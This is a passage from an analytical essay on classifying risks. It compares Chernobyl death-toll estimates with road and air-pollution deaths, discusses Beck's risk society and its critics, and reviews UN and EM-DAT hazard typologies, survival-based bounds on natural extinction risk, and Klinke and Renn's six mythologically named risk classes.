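Much of the disagreement over Chernobyl's death toll is about how large an area to include. The estimate of up to 4,000 deaths from UN agencies and governments covers only about 600,000 of the most exposed people. In 2006 the World Health Organization (WHO) added up to 5,000 deaths in less contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues covered most of Europe up to 2065 and estimated about 16,000, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, in a report for a Green member of the European Parliament, included the whole world and estimated 30,000 to 60,000.

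In 2009 the Russian biologist Alexei Yablokov and two colleagues published a figure much higher than these, 985,000 deaths by 2004. They compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions and attributed the difference to fallout. Radiation scientists have criticised this method, partly because death rates in the former Soviet Union rose sharply in the 1990s for other reasons, including drinking and the collapse of health services. Mythen's thesis gives a figure of nearly 750,000 and cites only a website for it.

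For comparison, the WHO estimates that road crashes killed 1.19 million people in 2021. The Health Effects Institute, an American research organisation, attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, and the WHO's figure is nearer 7 million. The table shows how long each cause takes, at those rates, to match Chernobyl's eventual death toll.

| Estimate for Chernobyl | Deaths in total | Time for roads to kill as many | Time for air pollution to kill as many |
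|---|---|---|---|
| UN agencies and governments | up to 4,000 | 30 hours | 4 hours |
| WHO | up to 9,000 | 3 days | 10 hours |
| Cardis and colleagues | about 16,000 | 5 days | 18 hours |
| Fairlie and Sumner | 30,000 to 60,000 | 9 to 18 days | 1 to 3 days |
| Yablokov and colleagues | 985,000 | 10 months | 6 or 7 weeks |

The choice of estimate matters a great deal for judging Chernobyl but hardly affects the comparison with road deaths. By every estimate except Yablokov's, road crashes kill as many people in three weeks as Chernobyl will over many decades.

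The deaths from air pollution are also statistical, in that researchers infer them from differences in death rates between people who breathe cleaner and dirtier air. Hardly any death certificate mentions pollution. One exception is that of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old London girl with severe asthma. In 2020, seven years after she died, a coroner named air pollution as one of the causes. A manufactured risk can therefore be invisible, hard to attribute to anyone and enormous without involving any single catastrophe. Beck lists air pollutants among the risks he has in mind, but the worst imaginable accident is a poor model for harm that occurs every day.

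The damage from Chernobyl went beyond deaths. The Soviet government and its successors moved about 350,000 people out of the contaminated areas, and many never recovered their old lives. Road crashes and air pollution also do great damage besides killing people, but they have not emptied whole towns for generations.

### Who breathes the smog

Beck's best-known slogan is "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He meant that the rich can avoid hunger but have to breathe the same air as everyone else. Scott replied that smog is just as hierarchical as poverty as long as some places have less of it. Mythen adds that the rich can often buy their way out of danger, and cites Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when many poor and mostly black residents had no way to leave New Orleans before the storm.

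The global figures support Scott and Mythen. According to the WHO, about nine in ten deaths from road crashes, and about the same share from outdoor air pollution, occur in low- and middle-income countries. The risk from cooking smoke is distributed even more unequally. Some two billion people cook over open fires or on smoky stoves, and the smoke kills around three million of them a year. A family that can afford an electric cooker avoids nearly all of this smoke.

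Beck wrote in his opening chapter that some people are more affected than others and that risks partly follow class. Mythen complains in his thesis that within a few pages Beck describes class and risk as working together, then as diverging, then as overlapping; no evidence could contradict all three descriptions. Beck nevertheless thought that pollution would "sooner or later" strike those who profit from it, which he called the boomerang effect. Mythen answers that this rarely happens.

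Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, connects this dispute to the objection about catastrophe, arguing that Beck could dismiss class only because he had an "undifferentiated, catastrophic account of risk". Money buys no safety if the only danger is one that kills everybody, but it buys a good deal when harms come in degrees. Imagine a town where a chemical plant's fumes drift over the eastern half. When people learn of the danger, houses in the west become more expensive, and the families who can't afford them end up in the east. The worse the fumes get, the more a family's wealth matters. Curran therefore concludes that class becomes more important as risks grow, the reverse of what Beck's slogan suggests.

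Beck (2013), in *Risk, class, crisis, hazards and cosmopolitan solidarity/risk community*, replied that he had never predicted more equality. He now said that global risks radicalise inequality, and that "class" is "too soft a category" to describe it. One of his examples is the financial crisis, in which states took over the risks of large banks and passed the cost to pensioners through austerity. He also wrote that climate change exposes people unequally, and that its catastrophic potential depends on how vulnerable they are. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that smog is democratic. The remaining disagreement is over whether "class", which sociologists usually apply within one country, is the right name for inequalities that cross borders.

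### Anticipating catastrophe

Beck's main reply to his critics is that they overlook the difference between a risk and a catastrophe. In his 2006 lecture he defined risk as "the anticipation of catastrophe". By this definition, a bomb is no longer a risk once it has gone off, and people are by then worrying about the next attack or about losing their civil liberties. He added that it is irrelevant whether the world is objectively safer than it used to be, because people who expect disaster feel compelled to act. In 2013 he complained that many readers confuse risk society with a "catastrophe society", which he compared to the *Titanic*. It is too late to act in a catastrophe society, but there is still time in a risk society.

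Beck had already made this point in the 1986 chapter, which describes risks as destruction "that has not yet happened but is threatening". Its example is nitrate from fertiliser, which had barely reached the deep groundwater, though German experts feared it would within years or decades.

The German forests support the reply. The predicted catastrophe never came, and scientists had probably overestimated the danger, but the expectation of it helped to get filters fitted to power stations, and the air became cleaner. Germany's response to Fukushima shows the reply's limits. In 2011 the government closed eight reactors within months and set a date for closing the rest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal and other fossil-fuel power stations had replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100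 people a year. Anticipation changed German politics whatever the odds of an accident, as Beck says it does, but whether the decision saved lives still depended partly on those odds.

Accepting the reply as a definition also means conceding much of what Scott and Mythen say, because it moves the catastrophe into the future without making it any smaller. If risk is the anticipation of catastrophe, then the chance of breaking a wrist on an icy pavement is not a risk, and neither is most of what insurers and doctors deal with. The definition also doesn't resolve the problem of lumping different dangers together, since an expected reactor accident differs from an expected loss of forests as much as the real events would.

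Reading Beck's theory as an account of what people anticipate makes Mythen's complaint about evidence more pressing, because such a theory needs evidence of what people anticipate. The everyday death tolls could help Beck. If governments act faster on a single reactor accident than on millions of deaths from dirty air, that suggests expectations influence politics more than the number of deaths does. But someone would have to show that the expectation caused the action, and explain why some dangers create such expectations and others don't.

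The reply leaves Beck more open to Campbell and Currie's charge that he equates risk with the perception of risk. In the lecture he says that without the mass media and symbolic forms, risks "are nothing at all". By that standard CFCs posed no risk during the decades when nobody suspected them, yet they are one of his own leading examples. Beck later called a similar objection important, in 2013, when he quoted at length from a study of hazardous waste, *The Historical Nature of Cities*. *The Historical Nature of Cities* argues that he merges actual with perceived risk, and it proposes studying hazards instead because they can be measured. If Beck had used separate words for a hazard and the anticipation of it, he could have said that CFCs were a hazard from the start and became a political issue only in the 1970s.

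### A poor model for all risk

The objection shows that Beck is wrong to use catastrophe as a model for risk in general. Reactor accidents are a bad guide to road crashes, cooking smoke and redundancies, because people can often calculate these dangers and can usually reduce them by spending money. A theory based on the worst cases will therefore be wrong about all of these.

The objection does not show that catastrophic risk is an empty category, because Scott and Mythen must be able to tell extreme dangers from ordinary ones to accuse Beck of confusing them. Comparing death tolls does not settle the matter either, because the comparison uses past averages. The number of road deaths changes little from year to year and will not suddenly rise fiftyfold, while a nuclear war could kill more people in a day than the roads do in a century. Curran's proposal to grade risks by damage and calculability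 is compatible with either a sharp boundary somewhere near the top of the scale or a gradual increase with no boundary.

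## Classifying risks by origin

Governments mostly classify risks by origin, usually dividing them into natural hazards, technological hazards, and societal hazards such as riots and wars. Beck and Giddens used a version of this division to describe historical change. Officials use it for tasks such as deciding which ministry plans for floods and which for gas leaks, or comparing losses between countries.

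### The official lists

The Sendai Framework, an agreement on reducing disaster risk that UN member states adopted in 2015, covers nearly every kind of hazard. According to PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework at a Glance*, it applies to both natural and human-made hazards and explicitly includes environmental, technological and biological ones. This wording doesn't specify which hazards governments should count, and in 2018 countries were still reporting mostly natural ones. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC), which represents scientific bodies around the world, therefore compiled a list of hazards with the help of several hundred experts.

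UNDRR and ISC's *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (2020) lists 302 hazards in eight groups: meteorological and hydrological, extraterrestrial, geological, environmental, chemical, biological, technological and societal. To limit the list, the experts included a hazard only if it could affect a whole community and people could measure where and when it happened and do something about it. Measles met these criteria, but thunderstorm asthma, in which a storm sets off asthma attacks, did not, because it mostly affects individuals and there was no specific way to prepare for it. The experts left out climate change because they considered it a driver of other hazards.

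The societal type was hard to define. The experts described societal hazards as those that come "entirely or predominantly" from human activities and choices. They recognised that this also covers technological and chemical hazards, so they restricted the type to a few processes such as violence and conflict. The final list has eight societal hazards and 88 biological ones. It includes armed conflict, but UNDRR's *Hazard*, which sets out the UN's official terminology, excludes armed conflict from human-made hazards. *Hazard* also adds a "socionatural" origin for hazards that combine natural and human causes.

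Origin matters less in the revised list described in UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025). The first list had four entries for tsunamis, divided by cause. The revisers merged these entries and moved the result from the geological to the meteorological and hydrological type. They merged them because a tsunami behaves the same way and does the same damage whatever its cause. Earthquakes that people induce, for instance by filling a reservoir, are now also grouped with all other earthquakes. This makes sense for someone sheltering from an earthquake, but a court deciding whether a gas company should pay for cracked walls still needs the distinction between induced and natural earthquakes, which now appears only in the entry's description of triggers.

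PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) gives the final list of 281 hazards, which does not include artificial intelligence. The closest entries are seven cyber hazards, including malware and phishing, all classified as technological.

A Belgian research centre uses a simpler scheme for EM-DAT, its database of disasters since 1900. EM-DAT's *Disaster Classification System* divides disasters into two main groups, natural and technological, according to what triggered them. For the years up to 2024, the database has about 17,400 natural records and 9,600 technological ones, and two-thirds of the technological records are transport accidents. Comparing the two groups' average death tolls would therefore largely mean comparing storms and floods with shipwrecks and bus crashes. The scheme has no societal group, and EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts*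 limits technological disasters to unintentional accidents, which excludes war and terrorism.

The two schemes often put the same event in different places:

| Event | Belgian database | UN list of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami | natural (geophysical) | meteorological and hydrological |
| Wildfire | natural (climatological) | environmental |
| Influenza pandemic | natural (biological) | biological |
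| Reactor accident after a tsunami | natural, if the tsunami counts as the trigger | technological |
| Famine caused by war | no category | no entry |
| Civil war | excluded | societal |

### Fukushima, Bengal and Wuhan

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-east Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. The reactors shut down as designed, and diesel generators kept the cooling pumps running for about 50 minutes. Then a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the generators, and three reactor cores melted over the next few days.

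The tsunami that triggered the Fukushima nuclear accident was natural, but the plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that waves there might exceed 15 metres and had not raised its defences. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, survived a wave of similar height because its builders had put it on higher ground. A commission of the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was "profoundly manmade".

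EM-DAT classifies disasters by their trigger, so the whole chain of events counts as natural. Its compilers can add a tag for an associated disaster, but only about 15% of entries have one. The UN list has separate entries for tsunamis, nuclear plant failures and "Natech", a technological accident set off by a natural hazard. Natech is the most useful of these categories for prevention, because it gives inspectors a reason to look for dangerous plants in places where the sea or ground movement might damage them.

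The number of deaths attributed to nuclear power also depends on the choice of category. The earthquake and tsunami left about 18,500 people dead or missing, most of whom drowned. More than 2,000 others in Fukushima prefecture, many of them old or ill, died from the strain of evacuation and its aftermath, and the government has attributed one death to radiation. Nuclear power's toll would include people who drowned a hundred kilometres from the reactors if all these deaths were classed as technological, and would leave out the evacuation deaths if they were all classed as natural.

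Famines fit a classification by origin even less well. When the Belgian compilers began sorting by trigger, they reclassified most famines as droughts. They had another class for famines not caused mainly by drought, but they removed it and its 14 entries in September 2023, according to EM-DAT's *Complex and Technological Hazards*. The UN list has no entry for famine.

These schemes miss the economic causes of famines such as Bengal's in 1943, which killed two to three million people. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal had only about 5% less food that year than the average of the previous five, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice, and farm labourers and fishermen could no longer afford it. An official who thought of the famine as a drought might have built irrigation canals, when the labourers needed money or cheap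 rice. Omitting such famines also makes societal disasters look much less deadly than they are.

Nobody has established how COVID-19 began. The virus may have passed from animals to people, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or escaped from a laboratory in the same city. In 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization reported that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak. The Belgian database puts epidemics in the natural group. The UN's biological type covers either origin, because UNDRR and ISC define it to include agents that "occur naturally or are deliberately or unintentionally released".

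Doctors can treat patients without knowing whether a pandemic began with wildlife or a laboratory leak, but the origin matters for preventing the next one because closing wildlife markets does nothing about laboratory leaks. Even so, it is sensible to guard against both without waiting for an answer.

### Are there any natural disasters?

Some researchers reject the whole category of natural disasters. Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner made the case in 1976 in the journal *Nature*, in an article called *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters*. The argument is easiest to see with the formula that PreventionWeb's *Hazard* gives:

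risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

If exposure or vulnerability is zero, so is the risk. UNDRR and ISC give the example of a magnitude 9 earthquake in a desert where nobody lives. Exposure and vulnerability depend on where people can afford to live, how well they build and which rules officials enforce. Every disaster therefore has social causes, which the label "natural" hides.

Two earthquakes in 2010 support the view that the harm from a natural hazard depends partly on human decisions. The one in Chile released about 500 times as much energy as the one in Haiti, but it killed roughly 500 people, while most estimates for Haiti are above 100,000. Haiti's earthquake was deadlier partly because it was shallow and close to the capital. But Chile also enforced a strict building code and Haiti did not, and most of the victims in Haiti died in collapsing buildings.

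Under the formula, risk is also zero when the hazard is zero, so the same reasoning would show that no disaster is social. The argument shows only that a natural hazard isn't enough to cause a disaster. That is a good reason to say "natural hazard" instead of "natural disaster", as UNDRR now recommends, and to be suspicious when officials blame a disaster on nature, but not to stop asking where the hazard came from.

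Origin still matters because it affects which terms in the formula people can change. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so Chile had to work on exposure and vulnerability. People can also remove the source of a manufactured hazard, as governments did when they agreed to phase out CFCs. Both patterns have exceptions. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, and nobody can easily remove the carbon dioxide already in the air.

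### What 200,000 years of survival shows

Origin might also help predict how likely a hazard is to cause harm. Researchers who study human extinction often distinguish between exogenous risks, which come from outside human activity, and endogenous risks, which people cause or strongly influence. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) class volcanoes, asteroids and exploding stars as exogenous, and climate change, nuclear war, AI and dangerous physics experiments as endogenous. They discuss all pandemics as endogenous, including those that start naturally.

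An upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes is unusually simple to estimate. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of time humanity has survived, because there are no past human extinctions to count. This limit is meant to cover every natural cause, including any that nobody has discovered.

Suppose that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, μ, has stayed constant. The probability of surviving for t years is then

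P = e^(−μt)

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. To find the risk at which surviving so long would be a one-in-a-million fluke, set P to one in a million and solve for μ:

e^(−200,000μ) = 1/1,000,000

μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 ≈ 13.8 / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069

This is a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000. If the true risk were higher, the chance of humans surviving until now would have been less than one in a million. The chance falls very quickly as the risk rises:

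| Assumed yearly risk | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | effectively zero |

The chance that the yearly risk is above 1 in 14,000 also depends on how plausible a high risk was before one looked at the record, so the calculation does not show that this chance is only one in a million. A risk just below the limit would still be alarming, since it would add up to about 0.7% a century.

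Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the real figure is much lower. Excluding risks that would have given humanity less than a 10% chance of surviving this long puts the limit at 1 in 87,000 per year. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. This is consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals.

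One objection is that only surviving species can study their past. If science takes a long time to develop, every species that studies its past will find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models. In the simplest, the ability to do science arises by chance, with the same probability each year. If the risk of extinction were high, the few species that reached science would mostly have reached it early and would find short records, whereas humans find a long one. In this model the one-in-a-million limit rises only from about 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

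The objection succeeds completely only if science always takes a fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years. Every species that developed science would then have a record like ours, so we could learn nothing from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because chance plays some part in nearly all biological and cultural change.

The limit applies only to extinction, not to lesser catastrophes such as the Black Death. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for UNDRR and ISC, contrast two estimates of volcanic risk for this century. One gives a chance as high as 1 in 6 of an eruption that could threaten civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate is 1 in 10,000. Sundaram and Mani treat Ord's figure as a serious underestimate, but he was estimating the chance of an eruption causing extinction or a permanent loss of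 humanity's potential, so both figures could be right.

Another difficulty is that an old hazard can strike a new kind of society. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the survival record doesn't reflect the fragility of modern civilisation. Solar storms did no obvious harm to Stone Age hunters, but a severe one today could damage power grids across several countries. Sundaram and Mani describe work on "pinch points", where even a moderate eruption could disrupt shipping lanes and undersea cables much of the world relies on.

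On the other hand, humanity now numbers more than eight billion, lives on every continent and can track asteroids. Modern societies are probably easier to disrupt than bands of hunters were, but killing everyone would now be harder. The limit is therefore reasonable for natural extinction, but we can learn little from it about the collapse of civilisation.

### Hazards without a long record

New technologies have no comparable record. Humanity has survived for 81 years since the first nuclear weapons were built in 1945. By the one-in-a-million standard, that record rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 6. For a five-year-old technology, it rules out only a yearly risk above about 94%.

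When a technology has a short record, evidence about its risk has to come from somewhere else, usually from knowledge of how it could do harm. The short record itself is not evidence of danger, since a new bicycle design has one too. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins show how little agreement such knowledge can produce. For engineered pathogens, they report both Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for this century and Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie's judgment that the chance of full extinction is "extremely low".

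Part of the risk from a manufactured hazard can have a longer record than humanity does. Cosmic rays have been producing more violent collisions than any particle accelerator for billions of years, which is some evidence that colliders won't destroy the Earth. The survival argument therefore depends on how long a hazard has existed without becoming more dangerous. It usually applies to natural hazards because most of them are old, but it applies only partly to a natural virus that can now cross the world by plane in a day.

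### Do people behave differently?

For emergency planners, the more immediate question is whether people will respond differently to a chemical leak than to a flood. Many governments make separate plans for each hazard. Quarantelli (1994) criticizes this practice in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*. Drawing on about forty years of research, he reports "no significant behavioral differences" between natural and technological disasters. The same kinds of warning persuade people to leave, whether the threat is a cyclone, a chemical spill or radioactive fallout. Hospitals also face the same problems, such as treating the less seriously injured first.

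Quarantelli concludes that communities should have one mainly general plan, with some instructions for particular hazards. He warns, for example, that firefighters who rush towards an unidentified chemical as they would towards a burning house can turn a small accident into a disaster.

The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania fits this pattern less easily. The governor advised the approximately 3,400 pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, but an estimated 144,000 people left. Officials facing a hurricane more often have to persuade people who want to stay, but this difference may have more to do with fear than with the origin of the risk. When Hurricane Rita approached Texas in 2005, a few weeks after Katrina, more than two million people fled, many from places that officials had not told them to leave.

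The evidence for a difference is stronger for the years after a disaster. The sociologist William Freudenburg argued that neighbours often draw together after a natural disaster, whereas a technological one can produce a "corrosive community", in which people quarrel over who was to blame and what the damage was. Steven Picou, Brent Marshall and Duane Gill found something like this in Cordova, an Alaskan fishing town harmed by the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In a 2004 study, they reported that involvement in the lawsuits was a major source of stress three and a half years after the spill. The main case lasted until 2008, when the US Supreme Court cut the punitive damages from $2.5 billion to about $500 million.

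These results are compatible with Quarantelli's, which mostly concern preparation and the emergency. A town can use the same sirens and buses for a flood and a chemical leak. But after the leak, it will probably need someone other than the chemical company to test the water, because many residents won't believe the company's results.

The difference in trust seems to depend more on blame than on whether the hazard was natural. Many people in New Orleans blamed army engineers for the flood after Hurricane Katrina because floodwalls the engineers had designed gave way. Intention seems to matter even more for mental health. In a 2002 review of studies of 160 groups of disaster victims, Fran Norris and colleagues found that survivors of mass violence were more likely to be severely affected than survivors of natural or technological disasters.

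People can also blame experts for a hazard that nobody caused. In 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, Italy, days after an official had told residents there was no danger. A court convicted him and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012, though appeal judges later cleared the scientists.

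## Classifying risks by their characteristics

Some typologies sort risks by traits such as how far the harm would spread, how long it would last and how well anyone can estimate it, regardless of where the risk comes from. This can put a volcano in the same class as a new disease, or a meteorite in the same class as a chemical plant.

Both of those pairings come from the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), which advises the federal government. The council compared 21 global risks for its 1998 annual report. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999) describes the scheme the council used. Ortwin Renn, a council member, and Andreas Klinke, one of its researchers, were mainly responsible for the scheme.

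### Eight criteria

Klinke and Renn (2006) recount in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* that the council surveyed experts, including social scientists, reviewed research on how people perceive risk, and looked at what several European countries were already doing. The council settled on eight criteria. The table defines them and applies them to an invented example, a large dam above a city.

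| Criterion | What it measures | The dam |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of damage | deaths, injuries, lost production and other harm | high, since thousands could drown |
| Probability of occurrence | how often the harm is likely to happen | low |
| Incertitude | what remains unknown after experts have estimated the first two | fairly low, since engineers have long records of dam failures |
| Ubiquity | how widely the damage spreads | low, since the water stays in the valley |
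| Persistency | how long the damage lasts | years at most for most of it |
| Irreversibility | whether people can restore the earlier state | low for buildings, total for deaths |
| Delay effect | the time between the initial event and the damage | minutes or hours |
| Potential of mobilisation | how far the risk offends people's interests and values and provokes conflict | high if the reservoir displaces villages, otherwise usually low |

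Klinke and Renn connect ubiquity with justice among people alive now, and persistency with justice between generations. Mobilisation differs from the other seven criteria because it describes how people react to a hazard, while the others describe the hazard and what experts know about it. A research centre in Stuttgart later divided mobilisation into four parts: unfair distribution of risks and benefits, psychological stress, social conflict, and spill-over into other fields such as financial markets. In the 2006 account, Klinke and Renn also list unfairness separately, which makes nine criteria, although they still call them eight.

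### Six classes

A regulator who rates a risk on these criteria first has to decide how much attention it needs. Klinke and Renn sort risks into three areas, which they compare to a traffic light. In the normal area, experts understand the risk well and the possible damage is limited, so probability multiplied by damage is a good guide. In the intermediate and intolerable areas, the estimates are unreliable or the damage could be very large or irreversible, so they think some aversion to risk is appropriate.

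The next step is to find a strategy for the risks outside the normal area. Rating eight criteria as high or low gives 256 combinations, and adding "uncertain" as a third rating gives 6,561. Klinke and Renn kept six. They reasoned that some criteria usually go together and that many combinations have few or no real examples, so they concentrated on risks with at least one extreme rating.

Klinke and Renn also left some risks out on purpose. They excluded great damage that is almost certain, because it is plainly intolerable and needs no further sorting. They also excluded small accidents that add up to many victims, such as car crashes, which are one of the world's largest causes of accidental death. They were looking for risks that ordinary regulation handles badly, and the size of the yearly toll doesn't identify those.

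They named the six classes after figures from Greek mythology:

| Class | Probability | Damage | Other deciding trait | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | low | high | none | science-based |
| Cyclops | uncertain | high | none | science-based, with some precaution |
| Pythia | uncertain | uncertain | none | precautionary |
| Pandora | uncertain | uncertain | high persistency | precautionary |
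| Cassandra | high | high | long delay | public discussion |
| Medusa | low | low | high mobilisation | public discussion |

Damocles had to eat a banquet under a sword that hung by a thread. His class contains nuclear power stations, large chemical works, dams and meteorites, which could do great damage but probably won't in any given year. The first priority is to reduce the damage an accident could do. After the Bhopal disaster, for example, DuPont redesigned a process so that it no longer had to store large amounts of the gas that had escaped there. Klinke and Renn also recommend strict liability, which makes operators pay for damage even if they were not at fault. The second priority is resilience, through spare safety systems and careful licensing, and the third is emergency management.

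The Cyclops class is named after the one-eyed giant because experts can see only one side of these risks. For earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and floods, they can estimate the worst damage but not how likely it is, often because the records are too short. Human behaviour can also make the probability hard to estimate, so this class also includes AIDS and the early-warning systems for nuclear attack. The first priority is to find out the probability through research and international monitoring. The second is to prevent surprises, for instance by making people who build on flood plains buy insurance. The third is again emergency planning.

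Pythia risks are named after the oracle at Delphi, who gave ambiguous answers. Experts suspect that such a risk could do harm but cannot estimate how much harm or how likely it is. Examples are a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, some uses of genetic engineering, and mad cow disease (BSE). In 2000 the epidemiologist Azra Ghani and her colleagues calculated that the human form of BSE might eventually affect as few as 63 people in Britain or as many as 136,000. The total so far is about 180. Klinke and Renn put precaution first for Pythia risks. They advise regulators to keep exposure as low as they reasonably can and to restrict the hazard to certain places or times while researchers learn more.

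The Pandora class of risks is named after the myth in which Pandora opened a box and released evils that nobody could put back. It covers persistent organic pollutants, such as the insecticide DDT, which break down slowly, spread around the world and build up in animals. By the time anyone discovers the harm, the chemical may be everywhere, so the first priority is to find substitutes, and containment has to be international. In 2001 governments agreed in the Stockholm Convention to ban or restrict twelve of these pollutants.

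Klinke and Renn name one class of risk after Cassandra, who foretold the fall of Troy and was not believed. The class includes gradual climate change and the loss of species. Both the damage and its probability are high and fairly well known, but much of the damage will come decades after its causes, so people can assume that somebody will find a remedy in time. Klinke and Renn therefore recommend building public awareness, since the obstacle is mainly political.

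The Medusa class covers risks that experts consider small but many people fear, such as the electromagnetic fields around power lines and phone masts. It is named after the mythical figure who turned people to stone with fear. The recommended strategy is to build confidence through further research, public participation and better communication.

These strategies aim to move a risk into the normal area, not to reduce it to zero. In the normal area, an agency can weigh costs against benefits in the usual way. Klinke and Renn expect every class of risk to need a mixture of strategies, and their scheme sets only which ones come first.

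### From a dam to a class

The ratings in the first table are enough to classify the dam. The damage could be high, which rules out Medusa. When the Banqiao dam in China failed in 1975, it killed at least 26,000 people, and some estimates are several times higher. The probability is low and reasonably well known, since historically about one large dam in 10,000 has failed each year. That rules out Cassandra, where the probability is high, and Cyclops, Pythia and Pandora, where it is uncertain, so only Damocles is left. The other ratings don't change this, because the harm would arrive quickly and stay in one valley.

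The authorities should therefore first limit the size of the possible disaster, perhaps by keeping the reservoir lower or refusing permission for new houses below it. Then they should improve the spillways and inspections, and finally install sirens and hold evacuation drills.

Now suppose that surveyors find a fault beneath the dam. The worst possible damage is the same, but the chance of failure now depends on the chance of an earthquake, so the dam also belongs in Cyclops. The first priority for risks in that class is to study the probability, and paying for geologists may mean spending less on spillways. Nuclear energy, which Klinke and Renn put in Damocles, also fit both classes at Fukushima, where the danger depended on the chance of a very large tsunami.

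Climate change also appears twice, as the "greenhouse effect" in Pythia and as "anthropogenic climate change" in Cassandra. Klinke and Renn explain that Pythia covers sudden or self-reinforcing changes and Cassandra covers gradual warming. This is sensible, but it means the classes sort scenarios, of the kind Kaplan and Garrick list, more than hazards. The same tonne of carbon dioxide contributes to both scenarios, so a government can't regulate it separately under each class. The difficulty is small here, since precaution and public persuasion both point towards lower emissions.

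A risk can change class without any change in the hazard. CFCs fitted no class until 1974, when chemists first suggested that they damaged the ozone layer. After that, they fitted Pythia or Pandora. By the late 1980s they were close to Cassandra, because scientists had measured the ozone hole but the skin cancers it would cause were still decades away.

### Who decides what belongs in Medusa

The mythical names can hide value judgements. Cassandra was always right, so anyone who calls something a Cassandra risk has already sided with the people giving the warning. Someone who calls a risk a Medusa has sided with the experts against the frightened public. Klinke and Renn write that argument, research and communication can defeat a Medusa, and they assume the experts will win the argument.

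British ministers treated BSE much like a Medusa risk in 1990. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras to show that beef was safe. Six years later the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. An agency that had classified BSE as a Pythia risk would have spent less effort on reassurance and more on keeping suspect tissue out of food. The government had already banned some cattle offal from human food in 1989, but its reassurances did lasting damage to its credibility.

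Klinke and Renn partly answer the charge of hidden values. They acknowledge that classification is "not a scientific task" but a way for expert opinion to inform political decisions. Where nobody disputes the data, they think experts can classify a risk almost automatically. Where experts disagree, they want someone to set out the evidence for each position and a political body to then deliberate on it. Where the public strongly opposes the experts' assessment, they want citizens to help classify the risk too. This procedure lets people challenge the values behind a label, although it would work better if nobody chose the label until after the discussion.

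In their 2006 article they also defend the myths, saying that they did not choose the names merely as illustrations. In their view, the stories reflect a period when Greek farmers were becoming more organised and people began to see the future as something they could shape. That may explain why the myths suit the subject, but "Medusa" is still not a neutral name.

Another objection is that the cut-offs are arbitrary. Klinke and Renn give no figures for "high" damage or "low" probability. A jumbo jet crash can kill several hundred people, which makes flying a Damocles risk if 500 deaths count as high, and probably a normal risk if they don't. Klinke and Renn acknowledge that risk managers have little time and want unambiguous rules. They offer the three traffic-light areas as the answer, but those areas need cut-offs too.

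An arbitrary cut-off can still be useful. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour works because every driver knows the number, even though nothing special happens to a car at that speed. The six classes lack such numbers, so two committees could agree on all the facts about a chemical plant and still put it in different classes. This matters more if a company's legal duties depend on the classes than if a government uses them to decide what to discuss first.

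### Great damage in five of the six classes

Three of the six classes, Damocles, Cyclops and Cassandra, require great damage. Nobody knows enough about Pythia and Pandora risks to rule it out, and only Medusa excludes it. If "catastrophe" means harm above some large size, it is possible in five of the six classes and does not correspond to any one of them.

Suppose four towns could each lose 10,000 people. The worst case is equally bad in all four, but a council that copied its neighbour's plan would waste its money, because the risks differ in other ways. The first town lies below a dam that engineers understand well, and its council should press for a lower water level. The second lies below a volcano with no recorded eruptions, and needs seismometers. In the third, a new chemical with unknown effects has entered the wells. Residents would be drinking the water while the council waited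 for better evidence, so it should find another supply now. The fourth stands on a coast that the sea will very probably flood in about sixty years, and its council mainly has to persuade voters to pay for measures that will benefit their grandchildren.

Size alone is therefore a rather poor basis for classifying risks if each class should call for different action. Size still matters, since emergency management is among the priorities for every class except Medusa, and the potential for catastrophe is one of the traits that take a risk out of the normal area. Large possible harm is thus a reason to treat a risk specially, but the choice of treatment depends mostly on what people know about the risk and when the harm would arrive.

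### A catastrophic factor among 93 technologies

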